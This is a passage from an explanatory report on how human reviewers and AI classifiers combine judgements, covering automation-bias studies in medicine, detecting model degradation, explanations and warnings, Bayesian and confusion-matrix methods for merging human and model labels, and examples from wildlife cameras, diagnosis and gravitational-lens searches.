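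*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups looked at the recommendations, which were optional. Physicians given error-free advice named the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 18.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6). The flawed group's advice contained errors in only half of its cases, so accuracy probably fell about twice as much on those cases. The trial doesn't show how much the course helped, because all participants had taken it.

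Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to reading such results as a problem with automation, arguing that people follow bad advice whoever gives it. Dratsch's and Qazi's experiments don't test this, because neither included wrong advice from a person. Gaube and colleagues tested it in an experiment published in 2021 as *Do as AI Say* and described in Springer Nature Communities' *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*. They showed radiologists and other physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice that was sometimes wrong, and attributed the advice either to an AI system or to a fellow radiologist. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever source the physicians thought it came from, even though radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they believed it was an AI's.

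The objection seems largely right about the psychology, so putting a human name on the model's answer, or showing the reviewer a colleague's answer first instead, won't protect her judgement. The two still differ in practice, because a colleague's mistakes vary from day to day, while a model may label every raccoon "fox", and every reviewer on the project would then see that label.

### When the model gets worse without anyone saying so

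In the experiments described so far, wrong answers were scattered among right ones. A model used at a new site or in a new season may instead get worse over time, and its reviewers would have to notice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated this with heart sounds in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*.

Forty-eight participants classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI described as 96% accurate. The paper calls the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The recordings came in four blocks of ten, and the AI's accuracy fell from 90% in the first block to 60%, 50% and 0% in the next three. In the last block, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was broken. Nobody told the participants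 whether their answers were right.

Participants working with the AI were right 81.5% of the time in the first block, less often than the AI itself. Their accuracy fell to 58.3% in the last block, where every AI recommendation was wrong, so this is also the rate at which they corrected its errors. A classifier is normally wrong every time, as the AI was here, when the items belong to a new class.

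Half of the participants classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer, and could then revise. The accuracy of their first answers, which show what people could do unaided, didn't change significantly from block to block, but their final answers got worse. In the last three blocks, participants with the AI did better than the AI but worse than people working alone.

Participants also grew less confident in their first answers, even though those answers were as accurate as before. Their confidence dropped before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed some.

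The trial can't separate the effect of the falling accuracy from the effect of the mismatched pictures in the last block. The blocks always came in the same order, and participants had almost no other information about the patient. A cardiologist with a patient in front of her might do better, though she would have less time and more distractions.

### Judging before seeing the answer

The most common recommendation for preventing automation bias is probably to ask reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the model's. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing because they make people think about the case. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and others in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, though people disliked the extra effort.

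In the heart-sound trial, judging before seeing the AI's answer didn't help. The researchers had predicted that people who judged first would override more of the AI's errors, but in the last block these participants were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported averages and spreads, runs from about 27 points worse for judging first to 2 points better. The gap could therefore be due to chance, but judging first is unlikely to have had a large benefit in that block.

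In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) got a different result when they tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians with an AI system that diagnosed skin conditions. Both groups deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI. The effect was particularly strong among physicians when a language model's written explanation came with the answer. However, deferring more does no harm when the AI is right, and the account gives no accuracy figures for seeing the AI's answer first or second.

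The difference may arise because giving a first answer helps a reviewer judge independently only if she is confident in that answer. Participants in the heart-sound trial rated their confidence slightly above 3 out of 5, where 3 meant "somewhat confident", and nearly half reported no professional experience. Many may have given up their first answers easily. If so, judging first should work better for an ecologist looking at a raccoon she knows well than for a volunteer looking at a blurred marten. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

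Even where judging first doesn't improve the final answer, it leaves a record that the model hasn't influenced. A project can use this record to notice when the model deteriorates. Suppose that a reviewer is right on 75% of heart sounds and that her errors are unrelated to the AI's. With two possible answers, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong. When the AI is 90% accurate, they should agree on

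0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70

or 70% of cases. At an AI accuracy of 60%, agreement falls to 55%, and at 0% it falls to 25%. A simple chart of agreement over time would show a decline that most participants in the trial missed. Final answers would show it less clearly, because people partly follow the AI. Agreement can also fall because a reviewer is tired or new, so someone needs to check a sample of the disagreements before blaming the model.

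### What an explanation adds to the label

Explanations are meant to let reviewers catch bad reasoning, but whether they do seems to depend on how much the reviewer already knows about the case.

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, used the same five professions as Chen and colleagues but recruited 200 people, and compared the label alone with the label plus highlighted words. They concentrated on 14 biographies that the model had got wrong. To measure how hard each one was, they gave it to people without any help and recorded the share *a* who chose the most popular answer. The difficulty score was

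*d* = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8

which is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if people spread evenly over the five professions. If 84% choose the same answer, *d* is 0.2.

On easy biographies, people who saw the highlights accepted fewer wrong labels than those who saw the label alone. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder and disappeared on the hardest ones. The researchers think people need some idea of the right answer before they can use an explanation to check the model's answer. For example, someone who can already tell that a biography describes a surgeon will notice that the highlighted words are irrelevant.

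People accepted more wrong labels with the model's help than without it at every level of difficulty, with or without highlights. They seemed unaware of this. Their ratings of how much they had thought about the AI's prediction did not clearly vary with difficulty or with whether they saw highlights.

For people who know little about the subject, a fluent explanation can be worse than a row of scores. Columbia DBMI reports that written explanations from a language model improved lay people's accuracy on skin conditions by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. No other explanation in the study changed accuracy as much. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* adds that people often found vague or generic reasons more convincing. Physicians resisted wrong advice much better, and did best when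 they saw the prediction without an explanation.

Explanations don't reliably protect trained reviewers from a bad model's errors either. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians' accuracy fell from a baseline of 73% to 61.7% when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that adding explanations raised accuracy only to 63.9%, an increase that could be due to chance.

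Average accuracy was higher with explanations in at least one study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. Its 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% with the model's predictions alone and 82.7% when the system also explained them, on a measure that gives equal weight to accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles. But 20 of the 76 did worse with explanations, and the averages combine cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong. The dermatologists could check an explanation against their own specialist knowledge, which fits Zhang and colleagues' account.

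For a wildlife project, this suggests that an explanation is most useful when the reviewer knows the animal. A heat map over the muzzle and tail might help an ecologist see why the model labeled a raccoon as a fox. The same map might just as easily persuade a volunteer who has never seen a raccoon that the label is correct.

### Warnings

Chiang and Yin found that a warning can make people rely less on a model when the data are unfamiliar. According to Zhang and colleagues, people had relied on the model more because they thought they were worse at the unfamiliar cases themselves. A warning therefore has to change how reviewers think they compare with the model. Telling them only that a case is strange may make them doubt themselves even more.

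General warnings such as "AI can make mistakes" are probably weaker than specific ones. The physicians in Qazi's study had spent 20 hours learning about language models and their faults, and flawed recommendations still misled them. With a warning like "This model has never seen a raccoon," a reviewer knows what the model can't output and can act on that. This is a guess based on the three routes to an override, because these studies didn't compare the two kinds of warning.

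### Withholding the label

A project can also hide the model's answer completely. The reviewer then works as a second reader, and the model can't bias her, but she loses its help on the cases it gets right, which may be most of them.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the model's accuracy on the cases she sees. Let *a* be that accuracy, *g* the number of points she gains from seeing the answer when the model is right, and *l* the number she loses when it is wrong. Showing the answer improves her accuracy only if

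*a* × *g* > (1 − *a*) × *l*

or, rearranged, if *a* is greater than *l* / (*g* + *l*). In Chen and colleagues' study, people with feature scores gained about 15 points when the model was right and lost about 19 when it was wrong, so the break-even accuracy was 57%. With similar cases they gained 20 and lost 5, which gives 20%. If Columbia DBMI's figures for lay people are percentage points, the break-even for written explanations was about 62%. In the heart-sound trial, the AI's answers were already doing harm in the block where it was 60% accurate.

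These tasks differ too much for a general threshold of about 60% to be safe, but anyone who has run a small trial of both screens can use the formula. It also shows why one screen may not suit every case. Showing the label will usually help on familiar pictures, where a classifier might be right 98% of the time, but it can only do harm on new classes, where *a* is zero.

A sensible arrangement would be to show the label on ordinary cases and hide it on those that a detector has flagged as unfamiliar, with "none of these" among the possible answers. Some flagged cases will actually be familiar, and the reviewer will do slightly worse on them without the label. Auditors should never see the label before they answer, because their job is to find errors that look convincing. Some evidence supports relying on people for unfamiliar cases. HospiMedica reports that in the skin study, people did better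 than the AI on images with atypical features or unrelated objects, while the AI did better when the signs of disease were subtle.

Tim Miller, whose proposal Zhang and colleagues discuss, would drop recommendations and have the AI help people explore and test their own hypotheses. An ecologist who thinks an animal is a raccoon could type "raccoon" and get reference photographs of raccoons and of animals often confused with them. She would come up with the hypothesis herself, whereas the model supplied all the candidate answers that Shi and colleagues showed their raters.

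### Letting reviewers learn from results

Most experiments on AI advice never tell participants whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis and found that only 10 gave participants the correct answers during the task. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases and no practice. These designs may understate how well people and models can perform together.

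They compared results with and without feedback on the same scale as before, where a positive number means the combination did better than either one alone.

| Studies | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| With explanations | −0.31 | +0.30 |

Explanations were associated with worse results when people got no feedback and with better results when they did. People may need to see outcomes to learn which explanations to trust. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

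The evidence for a real gain is weak. The 95% interval for feedback with explanations runs from −0.18 to +0.48, which includes zero, and it is based on only 24 results. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks or more motivated participants. But the direction of the effect stayed the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies one at a time.

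Feedback takes more effort to provide in a working project than in an experiment, because someone has to establish the right answers. If a project already audits a sample of its cases, it can use that sample to show each reviewer her own answer, the model's and the correct one while she still remembers the picture.

The choice of cases for feedback matters as much as the feedback itself. In three studies with detailed enough records, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a more accurate model when they had useful signals to learn from. Following the model is right on familiar data, but it could be a mistake when the data change. Dratsch and colleagues gave their radiologists ten correct suggestions to establish the system's credibility before the wrong ones began. A reviewer who gets feedback only on ordinary foxes learns to trust the model in much the same way before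 she sees her first raccoon. Her feedback should therefore cover unfamiliar animals, even if the project has to add photographs of them from elsewhere.

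## Combining the human answer with the model's

When a reviewer labels a picture without seeing the model's answer, the project has two answers but can record only one. The simplest method is to replace the model's label with the reviewer's. This is easy to explain, but it ignores the model's answer even where the model is far more reliable.

Another option is to accept whichever answer was given with more confidence. If the model gives "fox, 94%" and the reviewer is 80% sure that the animal is a raccoon, it is recorded as a fox. Like a confidence threshold, this rule accepts the model's confident errors. Rules of this kind brought no average gain in Shi and colleagues' study.

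Voting doesn't help with only two voters. If they disagree, there is no majority, and giving one of them more weight produces the same result as using that one alone. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, point out that a weighted vote between two sources can never be more accurate than the better one.

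One recommended method is to combine the person's answer with the model's using Bayesian inference, which takes into account how sure the model is about each picture and how reliable the reviewer's past answers have been.

### Multiplying the odds

Suppose the question is whether a picture shows a boar. The odds of a boar are its probability divided by the probability of no boar, so a probability of 30% means odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. Let *m* be the model's output and *h* the reviewer's answer. Bayes' rule gives

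odds(boar | *m*, *h*) = odds(boar | *m*) × P(*h* | boar, *m*) / P(*h* | no boar, *m*)

The last fraction is hard to estimate, because it requires the reviewer's record at every possible output of the model. It becomes much simpler if her errors are independent of the model's given the truth. Among pictures that do show boars, she is then equally likely to say "boar" whatever the model's output, and the same holds among pictures that don't. The *m* drops out of the fraction:

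odds(boar | *m*, *h*) = odds(boar | *m*) × P(*h* | boar) / P(*h* | no boar)

The remaining fraction is the likelihood ratio of her answer. If she recognises 80% of boars (her sensitivity) and reports a boar in 10% of pictures without one (her false alarm rate), her "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.10, or 8. If the model gives a 30% probability of a boar and she says yes, the odds are 0.43 × 8, or about 3.4, which is a probability of 77%.

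Counting pictures gives the same answer. If the model is well calibrated, 300 of every 1,000 pictures it rates as 30% likely to show a boar do show one. She says yes to 240 of those 300 and to 70 of the other 700, so she is right in 240 of 310 cases, or 77%, when she says yes. If she says no instead, the likelihood ratio is 0.20 / 0.90, and the probability of a boar falls from 30% to about 9%.

When the model gives a boar a probability between 11% and 82%, this reviewer's answer decides what is recorded, because a yes puts the combined probability above 50% and a no puts it below. Outside that range, the record follows the model's answer. The range is wider for a more accurate reviewer. If she recognised 95% of boars and raised false alarms on 1% of other pictures, her answer would decide every case between about 1% and 95%.

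### A confident model and a snowy boar

Suppose a boar covered in snow walks past and the model gives only a 1% probability that it is a boar. The reviewer says it is a boar. The formula multiplies the odds of 1/99 by 8, which gives a probability of 7.5%, so the boar is recorded as absent.

That conclusion would be right for familiar pictures. When a well-calibrated model gives a 1% probability of a boar, boars are so rare that most of the reviewer's yes answers are false alarms. But nobody has checked whether the model's 1% is accurate for pictures taken in snow. If the project ignores the model's output and starts from the share of all pictures at the site that show boars, say 10%, the same yes answer gives odds of 1/9 × 8, or a probability of 47%.

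That probability is still slightly below 50%, but it is high enough to justify asking a second reviewer. If that reviewer has the same record and independently says yes, the probability rises to 88%. If the software started from the model's 1% instead, two yeses would raise the probability to only 39%, and the software would reject both reviewers' answer.

A project doesn't have to choose between trusting the model fully and ignoring it. It can give the model a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

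log odds = log(base-rate odds) + *w* × [log(model's odds) − log(base-rate odds)] + log(likelihood ratio)

For the snowy boar, *w* = 1 gives 7.5%, *w* = 0 gives 47%, and *w* = 0.5 gives 21%.

The weight given to the model's output should fall as inputs become less familiar, because the output is evidence only if it differs between pictures with boars and pictures without them. At a site where 10% of pictures show boars, a well-calibrated output of 1% is 11 times as common among pictures without a boar as among pictures with one. If snow hides every feature the model uses, the model gives 1% to both kinds of picture equally often, so the output carries no information about boars and should get no weight. In light snow, the weight should be between zero and what it would be for familiar pictures.

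A project can set *w* by grouping its audited pictures by their scores from its detector for unfamiliar inputs, then finding the *w* that best predicts the true labels in each group. The reviewer's 80% and 10% also need to be estimated separately for each group, since snow may make boars harder for her to recognize too. With few audited pictures the estimates will be rough, but even a rough estimate is better than assuming that *w* is 1.

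Kerrigan and colleagues show that the model's confidence affects the accuracy of the combined answer. They varied how confident the classifiers' probabilities were while keeping their labels the same. The combination's error rate moved towards the model's own when the model was overconfident and towards the person's when it was underconfident. The error rate was lower when the model was well calibrated than at either extreme, but good calibration can't be assumed on unfamiliar data.

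Combining the two answers is harder when a project has no audited pictures of the new kind. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study a forecaster who knows how good her own forecasts are but knows only a minimum for how closely the model's forecasts track the truth. If her errors and the model's are uncorrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, giving the model some weight is sure to improve her forecasts. If their errors tend to go in the same direction, she can be sure of improving only if that minimum is high enough to outweigh the shared error. On real forecasting questions, Byun and Wilder found that people's and language models' errors tended to go in the same direction. Asking the models to concentrate on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it.

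### An entry for "none of these"

With more than two classes, one sensitivity and one false alarm rate are not enough. The reviewer's record becomes a confusion matrix, a table with a column for each true class and a row for each answer she can give. An entry might show that she labels 3% of deer as boars. Kerrigan and colleagues multiply each class's probability from the calibrated model by the matching entry, then divide by the total so that the results sum to one:

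P(class *j* | *h* = *i*, *m*) = φᵢⱼ *m*ⱼ / Σₖ φᵢₖ *m*ₖ

where *m*ⱼ is the model's probability for class *j* and φᵢⱼ is the share of pictures of class *j* that the reviewer labels *i*. In one of their examples, a person labelled a noisy photograph of a bear as a dog, while the model gave "bear" 78% after calibration. The combined answer was still "bear", at 74%.

This formula fails for a raccoon. Suppose the reviewer's form has no "none of these" option and she settles for "fox". If she labels 95% of foxes correctly and mistakes 2% of deer and boars for foxes, the formula raises the model's 94% probability for "fox" to 99.9%, because it treats her forced choice as independent confirmation.

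If the form has a "none of these" button, the matrix needs a row for that answer, filled in from the reviewer's record, and a column for new animals, with a starting probability. Without that column, the formula can't assign any probability to a new animal. For example, if the reviewer wrongly chooses "none of these" for 2% of deer, 2% of foxes and 2% of boars, that answer multiplies all three probabilities by 0.02, the factor cancels, and the probability of a fox stays at 94%.

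That starting probability has to come from outside the classifier, for example from an audit. Suppose 5% of pictures like this one show new animals, and the reviewer chooses "none of these" for 90% of new animals and 2% of known ones. Out of 1,000 such pictures, she gives this answer for 45 of the 50 new animals and 19 of the 950 known ones, so the probability that a picture she gives it for shows a new animal is 45/64, or 70%. If only 1% of pictures showed new animals, that probability would be 31%, and the project should ask for a second opinion before accepting her answer. If a detector had flagged the picture, and 14% of flagged pictures showed new animals, the probability would be 88%.

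Each reviewer needs her own confusion matrix, which is hard to estimate for a new volunteer. Kerrigan and colleagues needed as few as ten labelled pictures, because they started by assuming that people are mostly right and adjusted that assumption to fit the evidence. *L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) sorts earlier annotators into groups that make similar mistakes, then uses a short test to match each newcomer to a group. Both methods assume a fixed list of classes, so to learn how a volunteer uses "none of these", the project has to include some animals in her test that aren't on the list.

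### When both make the same mistake

The formula multiplies the model's evidence by the reviewer's, which is valid only if the two are separate. Suppose a picture is equally likely to show a fox or something else. The animal has a pointed muzzle, which multiplies the odds of a fox by four, and a ringed tail, which divides them by ten. The reviewer uses both features and gets odds of 4 to 10, or a 29% chance of a fox. The model uses only the muzzle and gives 80%.

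The model's answer adds no information, because the reviewer has already considered the muzzle, so the combined probability of a fox should still be 29%. Multiplying the odds as if the two answers were independent counts the muzzle twice and gives 62%, which changes the answer from raccoon back to fox.

How much this matters depends on how often people and models make the same errors. Kerrigan and colleagues found only weak dependence between human and model errors in two collections of everyday photographs. The person was more accurate than the model on both, yet adding the model's answer removed more than a third of the person's errors.

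| Error rate | Person | Model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (small photographs, 10 classes) | 4.6% | 6.1% | 2.9% |
| ImageNet-16H (noisy photographs, 16 classes) | 10.0% | 11.1% | 6.6% |

These conditions are favourable because the researchers estimated the confusion matrix and the calibration from pictures in the same collections they used for testing, so neither was out of date when they ran the test.

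*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) estimates the correlation between people's and models' confidence instead of assuming independence. In the study, 145 people classified distorted photographs of 16 kinds of everyday things and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks classified the same 4,800 images. The correlation in underlying confidence was about 0.7 between two people, between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks, and only about 0.4 between a person and a network.

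A project that already has one reviewer may gain more from adding a model than from adding a second reviewer, even if the model is less accurate than either person, but only up to a point. In Steyvers and colleagues' results, a person and a network together beat both two people and two networks only when their separate accuracies were similar, within a fairly narrow band. A lower correlation between the person and the network would widen the band, but it would still have limits even at a correlation of zero.

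The researchers also measured how much each piece of information contributed. On the most distorted images, combining only the person's and the network's labels gave 63.6% accuracy. Using the network's probabilities raised this to 70.7%, and adding the person's confidence rating raised it to 72.2%. Also correcting for the typical errors of the person and the network brought accuracy to 74.8%. A confidence rating takes the reviewer one extra click, so it is worth collecting.

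The networks were all old designs. Geirhos and colleagues' results suggest that newer models' errors may be more like people's, which would raise the correlation. Unfamiliar inputs might raise or lower it. A person who knows raccoons well is unlikely to share a model's error on one, but both may mistake a blurred marten in the dark for a polecat.

### Why the two percentages are not enough

Even if the person and the model both give well-calibrated probabilities, combining their answers can be less accurate than using either one alone. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved that any fixed rule for turning two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes or no is less accurate than *every* source alone on some set of cases, unless the rule essentially always follows the same source. The theorem covers averaging the probabilities, taking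 a majority vote and following the most confident source.

An example adapted from their proof shows how this can happen. A camera takes 64 pictures, six of which show boars.

| Pictures | Boar? | Reviewer's probability | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | 60% | 10% |
| 2 | No | 60% | 0% |
| 27 | No | 0% | 10% |
| 3 | Yes | 10% | 60% |
| 2 | No | 0% | 60% |
| 27 | No | 10% | 0% |

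The reviewer and the model are both perfectly calibrated. Each gives five pictures a 60% chance of showing a boar and thirty pictures a 10% chance, and three pictures in each group do show boars. If each answers "boar" when the probability is above 50%, each makes five errors.

Letting the more confident source decide misses all six boars. For each boar, one source gives 60% and the other gives 10%, and the rule uses the 10% because it is further from 50%. Averaging the two gives 35%, which also misses every boar.

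Answering "boar" whenever the reviewer gives 60% and the model gives 10% would get all 64 pictures right. But the theorem guarantees that the same rule does worse than both the reviewer and the model on some other set of pictures. A project can't tell from the percentages alone which kind of set it has. It needs to know how often there is a boar when the reviewer and the model give those percentages. That requires either cases with both answers and the correct label, or a good reason to believe that the reviewer's and the model's errors are independent.

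The theorem has one exception. If a calibrated source is completely certain, it is never wrong, so following it is always safe. Peng and colleagues suggest letting one side normally decide and having the other override only obvious mistakes. This suits the raccoon example, where a reviewer who can see the ringed tail and black mask may have no doubt. However, being 95% sure is not enough for the guarantee, and people who say they are certain are sometimes wrong. A project that allows such overrides should track how many are correct.

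The theorem applies to yes-or-no questions scored by the number of right answers. If probabilities are instead scored by their squared distance from the truth, simple averaging always does at least as well as the worst source. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to more than two classes. The theorem also assumes that the model is calibrated, which it isn't on unfamiliar data.

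### Doing the combination in one's head

In many workplaces, no formula combines the reviewer's answer with the model's, so a reviewer who sees the model's output has to decide how much weight to give it and allow for any evidence they both used. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how well professionals do this.

Researchers asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone and others with an AI system's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI system used only the image. The researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer, because many of the conditions being assessed have no definitive test.

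By that standard, the AI was better than 78% of the radiologists. Its chance of ranking a patient with a condition above one without it was 0.85. Statistically combining its probability with a radiologist's separate opinion raised that chance to 0.88, though the researchers fitted the combination to the study's own data, which may make this figure slightly too high.

Seeing the AI's probabilities did not bring radiologists' assessments closer to the experts' on average, although it moved their own probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's. Their assessments improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, but got worse when its probability was intermediate. The AI also helped radiologists who would have been uncertain without it, and worsened the assessments of those who would have been confident that nothing was wrong. Clinical history, which the model did not have, did improve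 their assessments, by about 4%, as in Meehl's broken-leg example.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the pattern to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own opinion, and they treated its probability as separate evidence although both came from the same X-ray. Giving the AI too little weight can't do harm by itself, because it still moves a radiologist in the right direction, but not far enough. Counting the same evidence twice, such as a shadow on the lung, can move her past the right answer. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which re-analysed the radiologists' data and ran a new experiment, also found that people gave AI advice too little weight.

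This is consistent with the experiments on automation bias, in which people accepted wrong answers far too readily. Those experiments looked at cases where the advice was wrong, while the weight here is an average over all cases. People who can't tell good advice from bad can follow good advice too little and still follow bad advice too much.

The researchers then worked out who should handle each case, given the AI's probability and the cost of a radiologist's time. The best choice was usually the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and rarely the radiologist with the AI's help. For unfamiliar data, this suggests showing the reviewer less of the AI's output and letting software combine the answers afterwards, although the study didn't separate X-rays by how much they resembled the AI's training data.

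### How much double counting costs

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, turned these two mistakes into a mathematical model of a worker advised by an AI. Each of them sees a number of cues, such as the muzzle and the tail. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's cues that the worker already has. A worker who neglects the overlap completely adds up the evidence as

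*l* = *l*_H + β × *l*_A

where *l*_H and *l*_A are the log odds from her own cues and from the AI's, and β is her trust in the AI. She says yes if the total is above zero.

A weak AI can make such a worker less accurate when λ, the share of its cues that she already has, is greater than 1 − β/2. That threshold is 50% if she trusts the AI fully (β = 1) and 75% if she trusts it half as much. Distrust therefore protects her from double counting, but she also gains less from an AI that has cues she doesn't.

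The loss is small in typical cases. Suppose a worker is right 76% of the time alone and fully trusts an AI that shares 90% of its cues with her. By Kong and colleagues' formula, an AI that is right 69% of the time lowers her accuracy to about 75%, and an AI that is right 76% of the time raises it to just under 77%. Almost all of the potential benefit is lost because the AI uses so few cues that she doesn't already have.

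They applied the model to an earlier experiment in which people answered exam questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with help from one of two older language models. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with this help, but people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have. Those who worked with the stronger model, GPT-4o, were right 85% of the time, compared with 88% for the model alone. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, people and model together were about as accurate as the model alone. The estimated overlap was low, around 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and the data ruled out people ignoring it completely.

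Kong and colleagues also simulated a rule that replaced people's final choice when they and the AI disagreed. The rule chose the answer more likely to be right, given the person's confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. It raised accuracy by 2.6 points with GPT-4o but lowered it by 1.4 points with Llama, the weaker model. The researchers think people could read Llama's reasoning and see when it was wrong, which the rule couldn't do. Software that combines only the two labels can't use what a reviewer would notice in the model's explanation, so a project should compare such a rule with the reviewer's own final choice on its own cases.

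Reducing the overlap between the information the model uses and the information the reviewer uses can also help. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Moehring suggests that a slightly weaker AI may help a team more if it uses information that people don't already have. For example, a wildlife model could use the time of day or an infrared reading, which a reviewer looking at a colour photograph might not consider.

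### Groups of doctors and language models

Voting becomes useful with three or more people. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, the majority is right about 90% of the time, but this falls to 80% if they always make the same errors. Real reviewers share some errors, so it can help to mix people and models, whose errors may overlap less.

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined diagnoses from physicians and five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The physicians had given 40,762 diagnoses for 2,133 written cases on an online medical platform, and the models diagnosed the same cases. Each physician or model could list several possible diagnoses in order.

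There was no fixed list of answers, so the researchers identified answers that meant the same disease by matching each one to an entry in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary that groups synonyms under one number. Each diagnosis scored 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, multiplied by a weight based on the source's past accuracy. The researchers then added each diagnosis's scores across sources. Suppose a physician with a weight of 1 lists pneumonia and then a blood clot in the lung, while a model with a weight of 1.2 lists the clot first. Pneumonia scores 1 and the clot scores 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7, so the group's first choice is the clot. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many had diagnosed only a few cases.

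The five models combined did better than 85% of the physicians. Adding physicians to the models still raised accuracy, and so did adding a model to a group of physicians. Replacing one physician in a group with one of the better models usually raised accuracy too. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, generally helped a little.

Combining answers helped because physicians and models made different errors. Individual physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of all cases, but when a model failed to list it, they still listed it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model. All five models are now well out of date, and newer ones probably leave fewer errors for physicians to correct. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* adds that the study used written cases instead of real patients and looked only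 at diagnosis, not treatment.

An open list of answers helps with unfamiliar inputs because a physician can name a disease that no model has suggested, and it still gets a score. But that score may be too low to win. If five models make the same mistake and one physician is right, the models' answer wins easily. Similarly, five classifiers trained on the same deer, foxes and boars would outvote an ecologist on every raccoon. A project that pools answers should therefore record the winning answer but also send any confident lone objection to someone for review.

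### Looking for gravitational lenses

Astronomers have combined networks, volunteers and experts on a much larger scale. The Euclid space telescope is surveying about a third of the sky, and they expect its images to contain around 100,000 strong gravitational lenses. In a strong lens, the gravity of one galaxy bends the light of another behind it, often into an arc or a ring. Only about one in 2,000 randomly chosen images would contain a lens.

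For an early release of Euclid data, five teams ran eight networks on about a million images to search for gravitational lenses. Volunteers then inspected around 100,000 of the images, about 65% of which had high scores from the networks, while the rest were chosen at random. Experts graded the highest-ranked images as confident, likely or possible lenses, or as unlikely to be lenses.

The random selection gave volunteers a chance to find lenses that every network had missed. The chance was small because 35,000 images drawn evenly from the whole set would contain only about 17 lenses. Without those images, though, the volunteers could have corrected only the networks' false alarms.

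The astronomers then combined the networks' scores with the volunteers' answers. They measured the resulting selection's purity, the share of selected images that are lenses, and its completeness, the share of all lenses that it includes. At 50% completeness, purity was 52%, give or take 2 points, compared with 0.05% for images chosen at random. If the million images contained 500 lenses, the selection would have about 480 images, 250 of them lenses. The combined selection was purer and more complete than those of the separate classifiers.

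Half of the lenses are missing from such a list, and the true share could be higher. Both figures use the experts' confident and likely grades as ground truth, but experts graded only images that had already scored well. A lens so odd that both the networks and the volunteers scored it low never reached an expert, so it doesn't count as missed. The grades are also opinions based on pictures, so if the experts all tend to reject some unusual kind of lens, a combination that finds it is marked wrong.

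The first main data release will require searching more than 300 million galaxies. If volunteers again inspect 100,000 images, they will see about one in 3,000 galaxies, compared with one in ten before, and the networks' scores will determine almost all of what they see.

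## Teaching the model the new things people have found

A reviewer who types "raccoon" corrects one record, but the classifier still labels the next raccoon "fox". To teach the model to recognise raccoons, people have to find more examples of them, decide what counts as one, add the class and retrain the model. They then have to check that it still recognises foxes.

The best-documented case of people doing all this comes from physics, where volunteers have been finding new kinds of noise in gravitational-wave detectors since 2016.

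### Noise with names

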